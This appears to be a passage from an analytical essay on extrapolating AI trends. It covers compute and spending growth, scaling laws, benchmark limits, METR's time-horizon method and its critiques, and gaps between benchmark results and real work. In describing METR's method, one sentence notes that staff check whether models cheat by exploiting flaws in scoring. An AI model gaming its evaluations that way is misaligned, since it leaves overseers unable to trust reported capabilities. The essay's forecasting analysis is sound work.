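AI has also improved faster than any technology Farmer and Lafond tested. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by about 1.2 doublings a year and supplied only 28 of the 6,391 forecasts. METR's original trend was 1.7 doublings a year, and the worked example uses two. If the link between speed and noise held at the example's pace, the yearly noise would be about 1.5 doublings by their straight-line fit, or 0.9 by their curved fit, instead of the 0.7 in the example. Even with independent shocks, the five-year interval would then be a factor of about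 2,000 or 100 either way, instead of 33. Both fits describe the 53 technologies reasonably well, but they differ this much here because neither had data on anything so fast.

AI's own costs resemble the costs of these technologies much more closely than AI capability does. The price of a fixed amount of computing is a unit cost like the others, and the price of getting a fixed score on a fixed test is close to one. For these prices, the pooled forecast errors are a reasonable guide to how wrong a trend forecast could be. For capability, they are better evidence that uncertainty grows quickly with the horizon than of how large it is. A forecaster who publishes a five-year capability interval narrower than the one from these cost data should explain why AI capability is more predictable than the cost of solar panels or memory chips.

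## How far can AI compute and spending trends be projected?

AI developers' spending and the computation it buys are measured in more consistent units than their models' capabilities, and were among the first AI trends that forecasters extrapolated. The best-known early trend looked steep and regular, but it broke down almost immediately.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which plotted the training compute of about 15 well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, had used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI warned that past growth couldn't be used to predict how long the trend would last.

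If the computation used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of May 2020 would have needed over 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which was released that month and was among the largest models at the time, needed about twice as much. The doubling time from AlexNet to GPT-3 is nearly five months. The earlier trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of computation.

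In 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, several of whom founded Epoch AI, published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered a longer series of 123 models. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. The team fitted a separate line to a group of unusually large models that began to appear in late 2015, whose training compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

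| Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 205,000× |
| Longer series, 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4× | 1,024× |
| Largest models only, 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3× | 64× |
| Longer series, before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5× | 8× |

The trend lines for 2010–2022 and for the largest models come from the same dataset, but their five-year forecasts differ by a factor of 16. A forecaster has to choose which models to include before fitting a trend, and a good fit doesn't show that the choice was right.

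OpenAI's trend line, extended to mid-2026, gives more than 10³² operations for the largest training run. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, uses a working figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 (comment on *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). If that is about right, the extrapolation was too high by a factor of at least 500,000, or about 19 doublings. An error that large could fall outside even the wide intervals from the technology-cost data. With five yearly changes of data and yearly noise of one doubling, a 95% interval for mid-2026 extends less than 14 doublings either way.

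### Newer estimates of compute, cost and price

Later estimates of compute growth agree more closely. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and Sarma and colleagues estimated four to six. The remaining difference matters for long forecasts, because five years of sixfold annual growth gives about 7.6 times as much compute as five years of fourfold annual growth.

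The cost of the largest training runs has grown more slowly than their compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated that this cost had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016. They counted the energy used and the share of the chips' value that a run uses up. Compute can grow faster than cost because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

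A developer's total compute spending also covers experiments and serving customers. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has been falling fast, but estimates of the rate vary widely. In a 2025 analysis, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI compared what customers paid over several years for models that reached a given score on a given test. They found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and colleagues, also from 2025, estimates that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a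 year. Over three years, a fivefold yearly fall would make a given capability 125 times cheaper, and a fiftyfold fall would make it 125,000 times cheaper. A forecast of what today's best model will cost to use in 2029 therefore depends heavily on which estimate the forecaster uses.

### Why spending has to bend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune reported them in October, add up to as much as $740 billion. That would be growth of 80% in a year. Four more years at the same rate give:

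$740 billion × 1.8⁴ ≈ $7.8 trillion in 2030

US output is about $32 trillion a year. If it grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, these four companies would be investing a fifth of it in 2030, about the same share as all US private investment today. Their investment would exceed total US output around 2033.

The comparison is rough because the totals include Amazon's warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the money goes to sites abroad. The growth rate also comes from just two years, one of which is still partly a plan. If the companies invest $700 billion in 2026 instead of $740 billion, the same calculation gives $5.9 trillion for 2030, a quarter less. Extending Anthropic's fourfold growth would be even less plausible, since it would take a single company from $40 billion to $10 trillion a year in four years.

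Forecasters who expect AI spending to level off should still project growth in compute, though at a slower rate, because each dollar buys more computation over time. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. If spending grows 80% a year, total computation grows about 2.5-fold a year and doubles every nine months. If spending then grew only as fast as the economy, at 5% a year, computation would grow about 1.5-fold a year and double every 22 months.

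### A ceiling without a date

Ryan Carey made a similar calculation in July 2018, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. He concluded that OpenAI's compute trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically, because the largest training runs would become unaffordable. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also judged the 3.4-month doubling unsustainable, citing cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties.

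They were right that such fast growth couldn't last. But it had already stopped by 2020, when the largest runs cost millions of dollars rather than billions, so the lack of money that Carey described can't have stopped it. Compute then kept growing for years, but more slowly. If Nesov's figure for Fable 5 is about right, the largest runs have grown more than a hundredfold since Lohn and Musser wrote. Anyone who concluded from either analysis that compute growth was nearly over would have been badly wrong.

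A limit on investment sets a latest possible date for the end of the trend, and that date depends surprisingly little on how high the limit is. If the four companies can't invest more than 5% of US output, growth of 80% a year has to end by early 2028. If they can invest up to 20%, it has to end by about 2030. Quadrupling the limit adds only two and a half years, because investment growing at 80% a year quadruples in about that time. Economic growth driven by AI would raise the limit, but it would have to be very fast to add many years.

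The earliest date is much harder to estimate, because investors can lose patience long before anyone runs out of money. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, almost unchanged since September. Four of OpenAI's computing contracts commit it to about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times its yearly revenue. OpenAI didn't confirm the revenue figure but said its business billings had doubled in the third quarter. The day after the report, shares in CoreWeave, which sells computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 12%. We can't tell from the ceiling calculation whether news like this will slow spending next year.

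### What scaling laws predict

Predicting what AI will be able to do takes more than a forecast of compute, even a perfect one. Forecasters usually connect compute to capabilities through scaling laws for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

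In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes and found a simple relationship. With *L* for the loss, *C* for compute used efficiently and *C*₀ for a constant:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Under this law, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

Other laboratories could repeat the experiment, and DeepMind did so in 2022 with more than 400 models. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They fitted a law with separate terms for the number of adjustable values in the model, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*:

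*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. To test the law, DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of its previous one on about four times as much text. The new model used the same compute and performed better. Within two years, new experiments had shown that the 2020 advice on how to allocate compute was wrong.

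Nobody can check the trend over calendar time this way. A scaling law contains no dates, so a forecaster still has to project future compute from the single history. The 2020 law implies that loss will fall by nearly 7% a year if compute grows fourfold a year, but by only 2% if growth slows to 1.5-fold. The law also assumes a fixed training method, while developers keep changing theirs.

### A lower loss is not a known skill

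The next step, predicting capability from loss, is less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Models with a loss below 0.8 on OpenAI's scale had shown major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, but he stressed that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

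Capability can also rise while the loss stays almost flat. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models. Part of the flatness could be an artefact, because OpenAI's models do not all divide text into the same units, and the choice of units affects the loss.

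Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarises the comparison he made between OpenAI's models, which uses scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
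| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest pretraining loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 scored higher. Developers had trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this training. A forecaster who knew all four losses in advance and ranked the models by them would have wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

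Loss and capability measures can also change speed separately. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while capability measures have not accelerated as much. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan's post also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes the low compute use to algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data, which he says has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he also thinks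 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the computation to a later stage of training. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the largest Claude models probably used more. He still halved his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 25,000. He also lowered his forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷. These two forecasts assume different numerical precision. Chips can do arithmetic at least twice as fast at lower precision, so even a count of operations is not quite a fixed unit.

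Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling every year, while most of its training runs stayed under 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Most of the money must therefore go to other things, such as experiments and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

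Spending is only loosely linked to training compute. A developer can double its budget without making its largest run any larger, or it could make that run ten times larger without spending more overall, by cutting back elsewhere. A ceiling on spending is therefore even less useful for predicting when training runs will stop growing than for predicting when spending will.

### What this does to compute-based forecasts

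Overestimating compute by the same factor for every model, such as four, doesn't change the growth rate. Errors distort the trend more if they are confined to recent models, whose developers have become more secretive. If compute seemed to grow fivefold a year for four years, but the last estimate was four times too high, true growth was only 3.5-fold a year. Over the 16 years since 2010, correcting the same error would lower estimated growth only from 5-fold to 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's disclosure therefore casts more doubt on recent growth rates than on the long trend.

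It also raises estimates of algorithmic progress, because someone who overestimates the compute behind a model gives its training methods too little credit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how this works. It models a capability score *S* as:

*S* = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*

Here *C* is training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with more compute, and *b* is the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, the paper compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used a single training method. The average *k* is 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. Overestimating a model's compute by a factor of four makes the estimate of *b* 0.23 too low, which understates algorithmic progress by about nine months.

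On these central estimates, better methods accounted for a little over half of the 0.55-unit yearly rise in the frontier score and more compute accounted for the rest, so progress would slow by nearly half if training compute stopped growing. But the three Llama generations gave very different results, and the full range for the yearly fall in compute requirements runs from a factor of 1 (no fall) to a factor of 50.

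That range matters more than any dispute about compute growth. Suppose that some level of capability would take 1,000 times today's largest training run with today's methods:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until reached, compute growing 4.5× a year | Years until reached, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | Never |
| 6× | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 50× | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Changing compute growth from fourfold to sixfold a year moves the date in the middle row by only about a quarter of a year. Forecasts built on a compute requirement, like Cotra's Biological Anchors, therefore depend heavily on how fast that requirement falls, which the compute series does not directly measure.

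The table treats compute and methods as separate, although they are linked. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a new model design saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A researcher who compares old and new methods only at the larger size will count the whole gain as algorithmic, even though it depended on the growth in compute. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. If spending stalled, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the threshold would be reached later than the "compute fixed" column shows.

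Compute remains useful for some forecasts. Sarma and colleagues argue that it has real predictive value because it reflects hardware economics and the bets investors make with their own money, though they want independent researchers to stress-test the models built on it. A data center under construction, for instance, is decent evidence of how much computation its owner will have next year, but much weaker evidence of what the owner's models will be able to do.

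Many forecasters now leave compute out. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used hindcasts to test six ways of predicting benchmark scores, some starting from compute and others from a model's release date. The forecasts that Apollo Research presents from this work use the release date to predict how highly people will rate a model against its rivals, then use that rating to predict benchmark scores. Release dates are public for every model, but a trend over dates combines growth in spending with improvements in methods, so it continues only if faster growth in one offsets any slowdown in the other.

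## Do AI benchmarks give a series worth extrapolating?

A forecaster who uses release dates instead of compute relies entirely on capability scores. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and percentages are hard to extrapolate even when models improve steadily.

### Floors, ceilings and replacements

If the best model's odds of getting a typical test question right rose sevenfold every year, the top scores over five years could be about 2%, 13%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The yearly gain would go from about 10 points to 38 and back to 10, although the pace of improvement never changed. Someone who extended the steep middle part would predict about 125% for the final year, while someone looking only at the last two scores might think progress had nearly stopped.

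The ends of the scale also hide differences between models. Lewis points out that a score of zero seldom means a model has no ability, and a perfect score doesn't mean it has mastered the subject. Two models can both score zero when one is close to solving the questions and the other is far from it.

Models also outgrow tests quickly. By January 2025, this had made it difficult to create a durable benchmark, according to *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025). A forecaster who wants a long series has to join each old test to the one that replaces it.

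Fabricio Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares the scores of six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using three scales. In ordinary percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a 1.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the gains were almost equal. On a logarithmic scale, the gain on MMLU-Pro was twice as large. So whether progress looks faster on MMLU-Pro, and by how much, depends on the scale. Six models are too few to establish which scale is right, and MMLU-Pro's different questions and more demanding reasoning also complicate the comparison.

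### From human task times to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is meant to avoid these problems. Its scale is human working time, so when models master the easier tasks, METR can add longer ones without starting a new series.

METR measures how long tasks take humans by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

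Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff check for cheating, such as a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring. With *p* for the probability of success and *t* for the human time, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A larger *α* means a stronger model, and a larger *β* means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon *h* is where:

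log₂ *h* = *α*/*β*

For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6 would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its chances vary widely among tasks of that length, evidently because length leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for an AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

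The fitted curve can lower a model's horizon when the model does better. METR (2026) explained in January that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Lewis describes a similar effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Changing all its failures on short tasks to successes lowers that horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

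### The top of the scale

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks. For version 1.1, it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31. The other 26 times are estimates, so the part of the scale that matters most for today's models depends largely on judgement.

The extra tasks made the results more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 arrived soon afterwards, with an estimate of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom. That is nearly four doublings, or more than two years of progress at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which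 left little evidence of where its success rate would fall below 50%.

With so few difficult tasks left, choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The 167-hour threshold in its forecast is about ten times that limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR doubted that her colleagues could create similar tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of 2026.

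Adding tasks can also change the apparent speed of past progress. In version 1.1, METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, GPT-5's estimated horizon went from 26 to 61 times that of the earliest GPT-4 version. Across the seven models Costa could compare, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

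### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR extended the suite again in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

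In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are informative about today's models but hard to use in a forecast. If none of the designs is useful, the score is zero, and nobody can tell from a zero whether useful designs are six months or ten years away. The time horizon, which was supposed to avoid that problem, works best for tasks that a program can mark. Those are also the tasks on which developers can most easily train models by reinforcement learning, because they can reward correct answers automatically. Progress on METR's automatically scored tasks may therefore be faster than on most other work.

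### Is every tenfold gain the same size?

METR fits a logistic curve in which each doubling of the human time *t* makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the logistic curve but replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible function that could bend anywhere to fit the data, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average.

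The function was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A typical 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an AI than a typical three-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that they weren't just fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their method was more accurate than a refined version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. The two methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models.

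This doesn't undermine METR's main finding of exponential growth in the horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. The growth comes from the data, since release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a plain ability score for each model, with no reference to hours. When rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore measure general ability on its tasks well, even where they measure hours poorly.

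That is a problem for a forecast of month-long tasks, because its threshold is in hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond the longest tasks in the current suite, which take about 30 hours. Progress from two-day tasks to month-long ones might come soon if difficulty levels off beyond a day, but it could take many years if difficulty rises more steeply.

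The method may also fail outside software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans took on a task poorly predicted AI success in METR's own video-understanding test and in a separate study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and concluded that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts.

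### Errors in the human times

METR's critics have also questioned its human data. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. Because METR bases its horizons on how long these people took, a biased sample could make every horizon wrong.

Anyone can test how much this matters for the trend, because METR publishes its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in an hour and three others gave up on counts as a one-hour task. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

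The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that changes every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At METR's original growth rate, even an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by only about eight months. Criticism of the human sample therefore weakens claims like "this model can do 12-hour tasks" much more than it weakens estimates of how fast horizons are growing.

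ErnestScribbler couldn't test one exception. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional. If the people timed on ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on one-minute tasks, progress from one minute to ten hours would have been 10.2 doublings instead of 9.2, and the true doubling time would be about a tenth shorter. A bias in the opposite direction would make it longer. Checking this requires data on which people attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

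### One source for most of the evidence

Reanalyzing METR's data can reveal mistakes in the calculations, but not whether a different set of tasks would give the same trend. Forecasters need other long-running measurements to check that, and Costa found few. In a sample of 62 AI systems up to August 2026, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. After weighting each source by its share of the results, Costa calculated that the results were as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally.

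The 52 results are valuable, but a flaw in the tasks would affect them all, so they are not independent confirmations. Costa chose the systems partly for his intended analysis, so the 73% describes his sample, not all published AI research.

The forecast Costa originally planned needed both training compute and a time horizon for each system, and only seven of the 62 had both. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 26 had time horizons but only eight had compute estimates. A line drawn through the seven complete cases would be a weak basis for a forecast, because they are clustered in time and because compute, training methods and ways of testing models all changed over the period. The missing data are likely to bias the forecast as well as widen its error, because the most secretive companies often build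 the strongest models.

### Capability has no agreed unit

Lewis's point that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale would apply even to a perfectly measured time horizon. Most tests of ability only give a ranking. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but that doesn't make them 50% better.

Taking time horizons at face value gives strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that 426-minute gain was larger than all the AI progress before it, though few people would describe the history of AI that way.

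On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 is an ordinary step of 1.3 doublings, but AI progress then looks linear rather than exponential. Lewis shows that the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each extra 6% adding about one doubling. He suggests that the exponential comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. That time multiplies as tasks get harder, from seconds for a sum to weeks for a problem far beyond someone's training. A steady gain in AI ability would then appear as exponential growth in human hours.

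The ECI has the same problem, because its intervals come from an assumed curve that converts scores into capability. Under Epoch AI's curve, going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark can represent the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the data about as well. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive, and there is no independent unit that could show which view was right.

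Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the models. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and Lewis thinks success on the longer tasks may be more sensitive to small differences in ability. Steady progress would then appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI added many new reasoning benchmarks at around the same time. Lewis considers this explanation far from conclusive, but it weakens the case for treating the two series as independent evidence of faster progress in 2024.

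Lewis's argument is a serious problem for claims that AI is improving twice as fast as before, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. It matters less for a dated forecast. A prediction that the horizon will pass 167 hours in 2029 is equally right or wrong on any scale that keeps the order, including hours and logarithms. The scale does affect which curve looks natural to extend, but hindcasts can compare those choices. METR's trend also wasn't guaranteed to appear, because METR timed people separately from the models and the results could have been too scattered to show one. The argument leaves open whether 167 hours on METR's tasks corresponds to anything outside them.

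### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Google and OpenAI have begun to publish how often AI agents complete real research tasks that the companies' staff give them. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these figures to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

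Part of this difference comes from whose time is measured. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled outsider who has never seen the project, and it found that its own engineers were roughly ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from its own code. If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, about a threefold gap remains. The time horizons in Naam's comparison are also estimates, converted from capability index scores using the rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If a model's score is ten points too high for its real ability on METR's tasks, its estimated horizon is four times as long as it should be.

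Still, a several-fold gap wouldn't be surprising, because real requests are much less tidy than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, so no single time horizon describes both kinds of task.

### Is the gap constant?

Defenders of the trend can accept almost all of this. If real work is always 33 times harder than the benchmark suggests, real-work horizons are five doublings behind but grow at the same rate. They reach each milestone about three years later if the doubling time is seven months, or 20 months later if it is four. METR's finding that different fields have similar growth rates at very different levels supports this view, and so does ErnestScribbler's result that errors in human times barely affect the doubling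 time.

The reply works only if the gap stays the same, and Naam says it is growing. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded in 2026 allow a rough check:

| Human time for the task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the rates METR has reported for its own tasks. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months over the same period, the gap grew by about 30%, too little to distinguish from error in such a crude calculation.

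At 80% success, however, the horizon given by the same curves hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, and the gap to the benchmark would have widened by a factor of about 2.6. These two values are less reliable because they lie far below the two-hour tasks that the curves were fitted to. But they agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

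OpenAI's agents may therefore be succeeding at more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on the short ones. Or researchers may be giving the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even if they were getting better at every kind of task. METR gives each new model mostly the same tasks, but people using agents at work don't.

So the gap is probably not constant, at least at 80% success, though less than a year of data is too little to tell how fast it is changing. Even a modest difference in growth rates matters over a long forecast. If benchmark horizons double every seven months and real-work horizons every ten months, a 33-fold gap grows to nearly 200-fold in five years. METR's series is regular enough to extrapolate for a year or so within the range of its tasks. Forecasting when AI will do a month of someone's actual job requires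 a separate series on real work, which has only just begun.

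## Can the record tell steady growth from a slowdown or a speed-up?

Forecasters who want to extend the time-horizon trend by more than a year or so have to decide whether it is steady, slowing down or speeding up. In early 2026, one analysis of METR's data concluded that progress might soon level off, while others found that its pace had doubled. Later models have exceeded the lowest proposed ceilings, and most of the evidence now points to a speed-up. We can't yet tell from the record how large the speed-up is or whether it is still growing.

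### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. With *L* for the ceiling, *k* for the early growth rate and *t*₀ for the date of the inflection point, the horizon *h* is:

*h* = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

At the inflection point, the gain in minutes per month stops rising and starts to shrink. METR had concluded that this point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues dated it to 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They claimed only that the data supported a plateau and continued exponential growth about equally well.

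A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4), so the fitted ceiling must be between three and four hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, but the model wasn't among the 15 included. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve on its own. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, five hours, was above the ceiling.

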